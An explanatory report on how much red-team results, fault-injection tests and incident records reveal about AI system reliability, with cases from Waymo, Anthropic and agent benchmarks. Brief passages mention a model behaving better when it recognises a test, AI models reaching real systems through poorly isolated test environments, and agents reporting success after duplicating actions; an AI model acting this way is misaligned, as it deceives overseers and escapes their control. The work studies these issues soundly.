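Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test result counts as evidence. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The method uses the **likelihood ratio**, the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

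Take a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, and suppose the model gives no harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, down from 50%. The change is small partly because the two rates are close together. But even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59 and the probability would fall only to 37%.

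Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean run above provides 0.375 bits. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same run would provide 3.8 bits and cut the odds that the model has the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. Even one harmful answer in 520 would then be evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate should produce about five. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

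The same calculation applies to a red-team campaign, in which attackers adapt to what they see. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. A reader can't tell from a reported success rate of 90% which kind of campaign produced it.

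Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not measured, and the method depends heavily on knowing the real rates. Suppose a team tries to measure its own rates, and its campaigns succeed against nine of ten unsafe systems and one of ten acceptable ones. The 95% intervals run from 55% to almost 100% for the unsafe systems and from nearly zero to 45% for the acceptable ones. At the unfavourable ends of these intervals, a failed campaign provides about 0.3 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. With 100 systems of each kind and the same proportions, it would provide at least 2.2 bits.

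Kaur acknowledges that the rate for acceptable systems is harder to obtain, because the team needs systems it already knows to be acceptable. If the team can only put an upper limit on this rate, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. Kaur insists that a campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first person's notes. Fixed tests have a similar problem, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of 25 and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to roughly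 150 independent ones.

Counts of successful attacks can mislead in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at three universities used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the researchers think many were rewordings of a few. When they retrained the model on each collection and tried new attacks, the version trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their weakness, though the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups.

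### Three claims that need different evidence

A red-team report can support several conclusions, and it helps to separate them. The figures for the refund agent are invented.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One case that others can reproduce | The agent paid twice for one returned item |
| A stated attacker finds it within a stated effort | Repeated campaigns with recorded effort | Three of five testers got a wrongful refund within 40 hours |
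| Users will meet it at a stated rate | The frequency of the triggering input in real use, and the failure rate on it | One wrongful refund in 250,000 tasks |

A red team can show that a failure exists by reproducing it, without a sample or a rate, even when the result is weak evidence about how often the system fails. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

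Supporting the claim about effort takes more than one campaign. Three successes among five testers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the shop would have learned that a tester can break its agent in a working week, but not much about how often testers would succeed. The claim also covers only testers like these, with the same access and 40 hours.

Neither result gives the rate at which users will meet the failure. The testers chose their claims because they seemed likely to work, so how often those claims appear in the test doesn't show how often customers make them. The shop would have to get that frequency from its records, as it did for split-payment returns, and for fraud it would have to know how hard attackers will try.

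A campaign that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either. Suppose every tester writes in English, a third of the shop's customers write in Portuguese, and the agent misreads the returns policy in Portuguese. The team could test for a year without finding a failure while the agent makes wrongful refunds every day. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the test inputs to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

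Such an assumption would need support. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real chat queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts might still be close to what real attackers send, because the queries came from ordinary chat. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. OpenAI compared red-team prompts with replayed conversations and found that the red-team prompts predicted changes in ordinary misbehaviour poorly.

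### What a failed search is worth

A sceptic might say that a red team's failure to find a flaw shows nothing, because a better team might have succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar point about 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, writing in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that they offer "no guarantees that someone with a more sophisticated approach couldn't get through". He advised against deploying a system in which such an attack could do irreversible damage.

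He is right that there is no guarantee, but a failed search still limits what that team could have missed with that much effort, if someone has measured how often the team finds flaws that exist. Suppose the shop makes 20 copies of its agent and plants a different flaw in each. The red team spends 40 hours on each copy, without knowing what to look for, and finds 16 of the flaws. It then spends 40 hours on the real agent and finds nothing.

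If the real agent had a flaw like the planted ones, the team would have had about a 20% chance of missing it. A manager who had put the probability of such a flaw at 50% should now lower it to about 17%. Twenty copies are too few to measure the team's success rate precisely, and if the team finds only 56% of such flaws (the bottom of the 95% interval), the probability is about 30%. Without the planted flaws, the manager would have no basis for either estimate. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities and could use them for the same purpose, but that almost none report how often their testers elicit those abilities.

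Testing an attacker on older models gives a rough check of its strength. In Anthropic's coding test, with extended reasoning off for both models, the same attacker broke eight of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and 38 of 40 against Opus 4.8. The low figure for Opus 5 therefore can't be explained by an attacker that was weak against every model. However, this attacker had practised on earlier models, so it may have been unusually good at exploiting their weaknesses. A planted flaw can mislead in the same way if it is easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. The measured success rate would also be too optimistic if a model recognised the test and behaved better during it.

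A second team that also finds nothing adds less evidence of reliability than it would if the two teams' misses were independent. Independent teams that each miss 20% of flaws would both miss only 4%, but teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools tend to overlook the same things. Success with one kind of flaw also doesn't show that a team would find another kind. If all 20 of the shop's planted flaws concern what customers write, finding 16 of them doesn't show whether the team would notice what the agent does when the refund-history service returns an empty reply.

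## Why can a large sample of tasks miss failures caused by broken dependencies?

A sample of ordinary traffic can miss an empty reply from the refund-history service as easily as a red team can. A broken service affects every task that needs it until someone repairs it, but it may then work perfectly for months, and a sample taken during those months won't include the failure.

The useful sample size for these failures is the number of **episodes** on record, or separate periods when a dependency was broken, overloaded or misconfigured. A month with a million tasks and a single two-hour outage contains one episode.

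### A fault that comes twice a year

Suppose the invented refund agent checks requests against the shop's payment ledger, the record of money received and paid out. Twice a year on average, a fault lasting two hours hides recent refunds, and the agent then pays wrongfully in 30% of its tasks (all the shop's figures are invented). With 1,000,000 tasks in a month of about 730 hours, the agent handles 1,370 tasks an hour, so

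wrongful refunds per episode = 2 hours × 1,370 tasks an hour × 0.3 ≈ 820

Two episodes a year cause about 1,640 wrongful refunds, or 137 a month on average.

The number of wrongful refunds in a month is rarely close to the average. If episodes occur at random, once every six months on average, the chance that a month contains none is e^(−1/6), or about 85%. The ledger causes no wrongful refunds in those months and about 820 in most of the others. The shop's clean review of 300,000 tasks seemed to show that wrongful refunds averaged at most about 10 a month, but it could easily have come from a month without an episode. The true average would then be almost 14 times that limit.

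Reviewing more tasks from the same month would make this worse. If the shop checked all million tasks and found nothing wrong, the zero-failure bound, which treats tasks as independent, would fall to 3 wrongful refunds a month. But one clean month rules out only rates above about three episodes a month. If episodes arrive at a rate of r a month, the chance of a month without one is e^(−r), which falls to 5% when r is about 3. Three episodes would cause nearly 2,500 wrongful refunds.

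The shop would learn more by reviewing fewer tasks over a longer time. If it reviewed 10,000 random tasks a month, the sample from a month with an episode would include about eight wrongful refunds, so the reviewers would almost certainly see at least one. Over a year they would check 120,000 tasks and have an 86% chance of catching an episode, compared with a 15% chance if they checked 300,000 tasks from a single month.

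Salako and Zhao's model of clustered failures doesn't solve the problem, at least in its simple form, because it makes each result depend only on the task before it, while a ledger fault lasts for thousands of tasks. During a ledger fault, the chance that one failure follows another is about 0.3, which raises the bound from 10 wrongful refunds a month to only 14.

Counting tasks also makes estimates look too precise when the record does contain failures. Suppose the shop reviews every task for a year and finds two episodes, with 1,640 wrongful refunds in total. If the refunds were independent, the 95% interval for the monthly average would be about 130 to 144. But two episodes in a year are compatible with a long-run frequency of 0.24 to 7.2 a year, or 17 to 495 wrongful refunds a month. Even that range assumes that all episodes are the same size, when a fault at three in the morning would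 affect few customers and a ledger that tends to fail under heavy load would affect many.

Waiting for better evidence could take a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that ledger faults cause fewer than 10 wrongful refunds a month on average, the shop would need about 20 years without one. It can do better by splitting the average into parts, as it did for split-payment returns:

average per month = episodes per month × tasks per episode × conditional failure probability

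The ledger's supplier may have many years of maintenance records, which show how often faults occur and how long they last without anyone having to check a refund. Tests that deliberately break the ledger can supply the last term.

The supplier's records can overstate how much experience the shops have with the ledger. Two years of records from 50 shops might count as 100 years of experience if each shop ran a separate copy, but only as two years if all 50 used the same central ledger, because each fault would then hit every shop at once.

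### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the customers the utility PG&E serves there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car first sends a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for the reply.

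Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number, and the remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

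Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The later filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, each recorded as a case in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these cases. People had to retrieve the remaining vehicles, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

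The stopped cars also took up emergency services' time. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from the city's 911 dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another out of the way. The agency admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and most emergency calls that day had nothing to do with driverless vehicles. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager accepted at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had not performed well.

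Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages, which is quite plausible. The hotline had a worse history. SFMTA says that one afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

### How a small backlog becomes a large one

A procedure that relies on human help can work well in a small outage and fail in a large one, because staff can answer only a limited number of requests an hour. Suppose ten people can each answer 30 requests an hour, or 300 in total. The table uses invented figures, with the first two waits calculated from the standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random and take two minutes each on average.

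| Situation | Requests an hour | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 150 | About 1 second |
| Small outage | 250 | About 35 seconds |
| Large outage | 400 | About 20 minutes after one hour, 40 after two |

Below 300 requests an hour, the staff catch up after every busy spell. At 400, the queue grows by 100 requests an hour for as long as the outage lasts. The large outage adds two and a half times as many requests as the small one, but after an hour the wait is more than 30 times as long. If the outage ends after two hours and requests fall back to 150 an hour, the staff still need another 80 minutes to clear the backlog.

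A small outage would have given little warning of this. A customer would barely notice a 35-second wait at a junction, and a safety team reviewing the records might reasonably conclude that the procedure works. A thousand tests of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well too, if they had been spread over many days and the staff had been free to answer each time.

Real traffic can make the backlog grow faster than in the table, because a waiting car blocks the cars behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning excess requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He calls this speculation, and Waymo has not published enough detail to check it.

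The ordinary load on the remote staff isn't public either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That could be enough if cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote assistants step in. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate how large an outage the staff could handle.

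A ledger fault could cause the same problem for the refund agent without any fraud. If the fault made every claim look doubtful, 1,370 claims an hour would go to staff who can check only 40, and the agent would automatically pay almost all the rest.

### Crossings and stoppages don't make a failure rate

The 1,593 stoppages and the 7,000 crossings count different things, so their ratio, 23%, is not the rate at which Waymo's cars failed at dark signals. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or another driver's behaviour, and Waymo notes that only an expert reviewing each stop could be sure that the car needed help. A car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed could appear in both totals.

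Stops are easy to confuse with vehicles. SFCTA's account of the March hearing refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" that stalled, although only 829 were in the area. The average was nearly two long stops per vehicle, but some vehicles may have had many and others none.

A meaningful rate would be the share of approaches to dark signals that ended in a long wait for confirmation. Even this rate would combine several hours when the staff kept up and a much worse period when they didn't. If someone had calculated it at 4 pm, it would probably have looked excellent. All 7,000 crossings also come from one blackout, so they give little idea of what would happen in a blackout of a different size or at a different time of day.

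Waymo has since changed the procedure. It now has an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo product director told the hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This addresses the cause of the backlog, but only another large outage, or a realistic simulation of one, would show how well it works.

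Waymo sometimes avoids dangerous conditions. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company decided to stop rides ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving. The precaution is sensible, but it also keeps storms out of Waymo's driving record, so a low failure rate in that record would not apply to driving in storms.

### Three faults behind an unchanged model

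A broken dependency can make some of a service's answers worse while the service still appears to be running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025. They affected the equipment and software that run the Claude models, not the models themselves.

| What went wrong | When it began | Effect | Share of requests affected |
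|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Server configuration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in computer code | Not published |
| Word selection | Late August | The program that picks each next word sometimes lost the most likely one | Not published |

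The routing fault began small and grew after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread work over servers, reaching its worst hour two days later. A sample from early August would have been accurate for early August but would have underestimated the fault in that hour by a factor of 20. That factor compares the percentages of requests sent to the wrong servers, because Anthropic doesn't report how many answers were wrong.

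The failures also clustered on particular users. Once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A random sample of single requests could estimate the 0.8% correctly without revealing that some users were getting repeated degraded answers.

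The word-selection fault came from a compiler bug that had been hidden for months. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely next words, and the bug occasionally made this method return completely wrong results. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it happened to mask the bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the bug. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and it also depended on which unrelated operations ran before or after it. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, so no collection of test prompts could reliably trigger the bug.

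Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released changes to small groups first, but these checks missed the faults. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault in one step doesn't always spoil the final answer. The evaluations were too noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made users' complaints look like random variation. The growing number of complaints led Anthropic to investigate.

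Noise in test scores can hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and misrouting lowers its score by half a mark on average for each affected question. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone can move a score by about 2.5 points either way. With 16% misrouted, as in the bad hour, the score falls by 8 points and the fault is obvious. Testers would see this drop only if they ran the test during that hour, through the same routing system as the customers.

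Anthropic has responded by promising to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous testing should catch more episodes, and sooner. But three faults are still too few to reliably estimate how often such faults will occur, however many requests they affected.

Test environments are dependencies too. In several incidents in 2026, AI models reached real systems because their test environments were not isolated correctly.

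### When the backup fails at the same time

A company that worries about outages can pay for a backup. Suppose the refund agent uses a model from one provider and switches to a second when the first is unavailable. If each provider is down 0.1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, which is one part in a million, or about 32 seconds a year.

The multiplication is valid only if the two providers share nothing that can fail. A **common-cause failure** is the failure of several components, or many tasks, from one cause. For example, two providers might rent the same data centre or depend on the same network company, and a fault there would take both down.

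Safety engineers in the nuclear industry and elsewhere often describe this with the **beta-factor model**. It divides each component's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that bring down all the components together, and the rest occur independently. If each provider is down for a fraction u of the time, then

both down = βu + [(1 − β)u]²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that two separate outages overlap. With u = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.0001 and 0.00000081, so both providers are down about 0.01% of the time.

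| Share of outages with a common cause (β) | Both providers down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |

The backup is still worth having, since one provider alone would be down for almost nine hours a year. But when a tenth of outages are shared, joint downtime is about 100 times what it would be if outages were independent, and over 99% of it comes from shared causes. A third provider would hardly help, because in this model a common cause takes down all three. The shop would gain more by choosing a second provider with different suppliers. A real cause might affect only two of the three providers, which the basic model doesn't allow for.

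Estimating β from experience is difficult because shared outages are rarer than outages overall. If each outage lasts two hours, a provider that is down 0.1% of the time has about 4.4 outages a year. With β at 10%, a shared outage occurs about once every 2.3 years, and the chance of a year without one is about 65%. Such a year rules out only rates above about three shared outages a year, so as many as two-thirds of each provider's outages could still have a common cause. The shop would instead have to ask the providers which companies' buildings, networks and power supplies they use.

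Safeguards can share a cause with the failure they are supposed to contain. In San Francisco, the blackout that knocked out the traffic lights also cut power at some of Waymo's facilities, so the company began bringing cars back to its depot at about 3 pm. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed replies to the hotline as well as to the cars. The city's 911 dispatchers were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day and had less time to wait on hold. An assessor who multiplied the separate chances of a stuck car, a slow remote assistant and an unanswered hotline would have judged the combination almost impossible.

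### Several AI services in one morning

On 3 September 2026, an outage at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, disrupted Grok, the chatbot of the AI company SpaceXAI, for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI also rents out computing capacity, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes its apology to other affected companies, which it did not name.

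Claude began returning more errors at about the same time as Grok and recovered nearly three hours later, by 9:16 am Pacific time. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which makes a shared cause plausible. But Anthropic had not confirmed a connection when Engadget reported on the outage.

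ChatGPT also had trouble that morning, which OpenAI attributed to a routing error that began at about 7:43 am, more than an hour after Grok's problems. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information had not established a common cause for the three companies. ITPro mentions a theory among users that people who had lost access to Grok and Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If that were true, one provider's failure would have increased the load on another, linking the outages even though the companies' equipment was separate. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention such a surge.

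The clearest case of a service failing because of its suppliers is Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several providers. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* recounts that Cursor blamed its problems that day on simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude. An analyst interviewed by ITPro recommended that businesses use several models so that they can switch when one fails. That is good advice for ordinary outages, but access to several models didn't prevent Cursor's problems that day.

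A company that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have had trouble with both at the same time for more than two and a half hours. If two providers failed independently and each was down 0.1% of the time, their overlapping downtime would take about 300 years to add up to that much.

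## What do fault-injection tests of AI agents show?

**Fault injection** means deliberately breaking a component, or corrupting what it returns, to see how the system responds. The invented shop's payment ledger has only about two episodes of failure a year, so the shop could learn much faster by breaking a copy of the ledger than by waiting for the real one to fail.

The tester chooses a fault, where it occurs, and when it starts and stops. The agent then does the same task with and without the fault, and the tester compares the outcomes. The shop might run 500 old refund requests against a healthy copy of the ledger, then run them again with recent refunds hidden. If the agent pays wrongfully in 150 of the faulted runs and none of the healthy ones, its conditional failure probability under this fault is 30%, give or take 4 percentage points (all the shop's figures are invented).

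The healthy runs matter because agents also fail when nothing is broken, and the testing software can itself cause problems. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every task three ways: without the injection software, with the software running but its faults switched off, and with the faults on. They also checked whether the faults had occurred, and found that 12% of the runs with faults on had none, sometimes because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs raised the measured loss of quality from 60% to 67%.

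Fault injection is much older than AI agents. As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Messages Go Wrong*, engineers first used it to imitate hardware faults in processors and memory, and later to disrupt messages between programs on different computers. Netflix extended it with the "Simian Army", a set of tools that caused failures in the company's live systems to check that the systems could withstand them. This practice became known as **chaos engineering**.

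### Loud and silent faults

A **loud fault** produces a visible sign of trouble, such as a timeout or an error code. A **silent fault** produces a normal-looking reply that is wrong, such as outdated data or a report of success for an update that never took effect. A timeout from the refund-history service at least gives the agent a reason to stop, but if the service wrongly returns an empty history, the agent gets the same reply as it would for a customer who has never had a refund.

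Zhou and colleagues studied systems in which several AI agents pass messages to one another. They ran more than 29,000 tests, and in many of them they dropped, delayed or corrupted messages. Among 8,335 failed tasks with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. When the fault had removed part of a message, the share was 76.2%, probably because such a message can still read normally.

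A loud fault can also leave the agent without the most important information. A timeout shows the refund agent that something went wrong, but not whether the payment went through first.

### Different faults, different damage

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. The 1,280 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. The agents completed 98.75% of tasks when timeouts were the only fault, and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each figure comes from only 80 runs, and the difference between 79 successes and 75 could well be chance.

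Iannillo and colleagues found much greater damage when they tested tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Their 1,350 runs covered 25 tasks, three agent frameworks (the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls), and two sizes of an open model from OpenAI. Faults cut the average task-completion score, assigned by another model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. More than 90% of the faulted runs still finished, usually with a much worse answer.

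The two studies score results differently, but the choice of faults probably matters more. Most of the faults in Gupta's study could clear if the agent tried again. About 91% of the faults in the MCP study's mix were permanent, so retrying the same tool was useless. The same agent could therefore do well in the first study and badly in the second.

Iannillo and colleagues also tested whether a larger model tolerates faults better. Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter model kept about the same share of its normal score as the 20-billion-parameter one. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better for the larger model, so it could still have a substantial advantage. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is too strong for this evidence, although the researchers acknowledge the uncertainty in the text.

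The choice of framework seemed to matter more, but this is also uncertain because the frameworks did not receive the same number of faults. One of the two that lost more quality received an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for the one that lost the least.

An agent can also score well despite a failure. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory instead of using its tools, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. That may be harmless for unit conversions, but a refund agent that guessed a customer's payment history could also score well.

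### When trying again pays twice

Retrying is usually safe when an agent is looking something up, but retrying a payment can mean paying twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether agents repeat completed actions, using nine recent models and 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A hidden record of every completed action showed any duplicates.

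The table gives the results for the strongest models, which had instructions to perform each action exactly once.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

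When only the reply was lost, these models usually checked whether the action had taken effect and saw that it had. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so the agent sent another request and both took effect.

Li proves that checking before retrying cannot fully solve this problem. If a request is lost for good, the agent must send another to finish the task. If the request is only slow and will arrive after the agent has stopped waiting, every check before it arrives gives the same result as if it were lost. An agent that retries in the first case will therefore also retry in the second. Waiting longer helps only if someone knows the maximum delay.

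*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that checking before a retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested. Li found a similar benefit when replies were lost, but a much smaller one when requests were delayed.

A better solution is an **idempotency key**, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The service carries out only one request with that label. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

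Small differences in wording can cause that mistake. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. Luna correctly reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they described the extra key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes with either description.

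Preventing a second payment also doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded model responses through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. The full version produced no duplicate actions in 200 crash and replay tests, while each simpler version produced 117. When Xu switched off the step that checks what happened after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect in any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action.

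A better model probably helps mainly when the information or tools needed for recovery are still available. This would help explain why Li found large differences between models when a check could reveal what had happened, while Iannillo and colleagues found no clear benefit from using a larger model when most faults were permanent. The comparison is loose, though, because Iannillo and colleagues tested only two models from one family.

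An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it has recovered. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

### The same error in a different place

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models to see whether the way an error is reported to a model changes what the model does next. Agents normally receive an error as the result of a tool call. When a temporary failure was reported this way, five of six small and medium-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in a note attached to the user's message, those five models acted correctly almost every time.

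The same change could also do harm. When an error was permanent and Llama-3.3-70B should have stopped, it did so in 95% of cases with the original format. It stopped in only 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and put the error and advice in a note. When they kept the failed call and put the same note after it in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

Woo and colleagues built this last format into the software that runs the models. The change raised success on visible errors in one public benchmark by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which also included silent corruption. The researchers suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change the final result of a long task.

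So a measured conditional failure probability is a property of the whole system, including the format of its error messages. If the shop replaced its ledger's real error messages with tidier ones for the test, it could get the wrong probability for its own agent.

Woo and colleagues also warn against applying their retry advice to payments. Their note tells the model that a repeated call should succeed, but they tested it on tasks where repeating the call was safe. For a refund, retrying after a timeout could produce the same kind of duplicates that Li measured.

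### Did the agent see the contrary evidence?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether an agent that acted on false information had seen evidence against it, and when. Without this check, a tester may conclude that the agent ignored evidence it had not yet seen.

The study used simulated customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. It covered 1,191 runs with injected faults across five agent configurations: two DeepSeek models, two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5. Each configuration faced a fault only on tasks it had already solved without one. In every case, the agent could have found evidence against the false information before using it.

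An agent "adopts" a fault if it treats the false information as true, for example by telling a customer that a flight has been changed when it hasn't. The table shows adoption in each configuration's first round of runs and excludes a few control cases and runs that reviewers could not classify.

| Fault | Where the contrary evidence was | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated too early | Outbound date in the same reply | 149 of 149 |
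| Wrong type of payment | Payment identifier in the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | Product record, once matched to the item | 47 of 58 |
| Success reported for a change that never happened | The reservation, if the agent read it again | 101 of 141 |

With the false report of success, the agent adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 44 of those 101 runs, it eventually saw that the reservation was unchanged. Only 17 of the 44 could count as ignoring the evidence, because the agent saw it before first using the false information. In the other 27, it saw the evidence only after it had told the customer or acted. In the remaining 57 of the 101 runs, it never saw the evidence.

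Combining the published counts shows how much the timing matters.

| When the agent saw the contrary evidence | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

When agents saw the evidence in time, they adopted the fault in 30% of runs. This is the relevant rate for claims that agents disregard contrary evidence. The 72% figure also reflects a separate problem, which is that agents often rely on a tool's report without first looking for evidence.

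Failing to look can still be a serious mistake, since a careful agent might read a reservation again before confirming a change. A developer could fix this by making the agent check every important update, whereas an agent that has already seen the evidence and misjudged it may need a better model or a fixed rule. In a paired test, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again. The number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

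The 30% is also an average over very different agents. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek's larger model never saw it in 30 runs and adopted the fault every time, so the test doesn't show how that model would have treated the evidence. The measured difference between the two models is in how often they checked, but an assessor who compared only their adoption rates could easily conclude that one reasons better.

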